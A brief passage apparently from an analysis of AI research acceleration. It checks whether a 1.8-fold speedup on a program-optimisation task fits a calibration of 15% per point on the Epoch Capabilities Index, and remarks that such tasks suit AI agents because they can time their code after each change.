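A 1.8-fold gain would reach the 15% per point in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues only if all research sped up as much as this task and the two models were less than about four points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If researchers' work makes up a third of research effort and nothing else improved, the gap would have to be under 1.3 points. Making a program run faster also suits AI agents unusually well, because they can time the program after every change.
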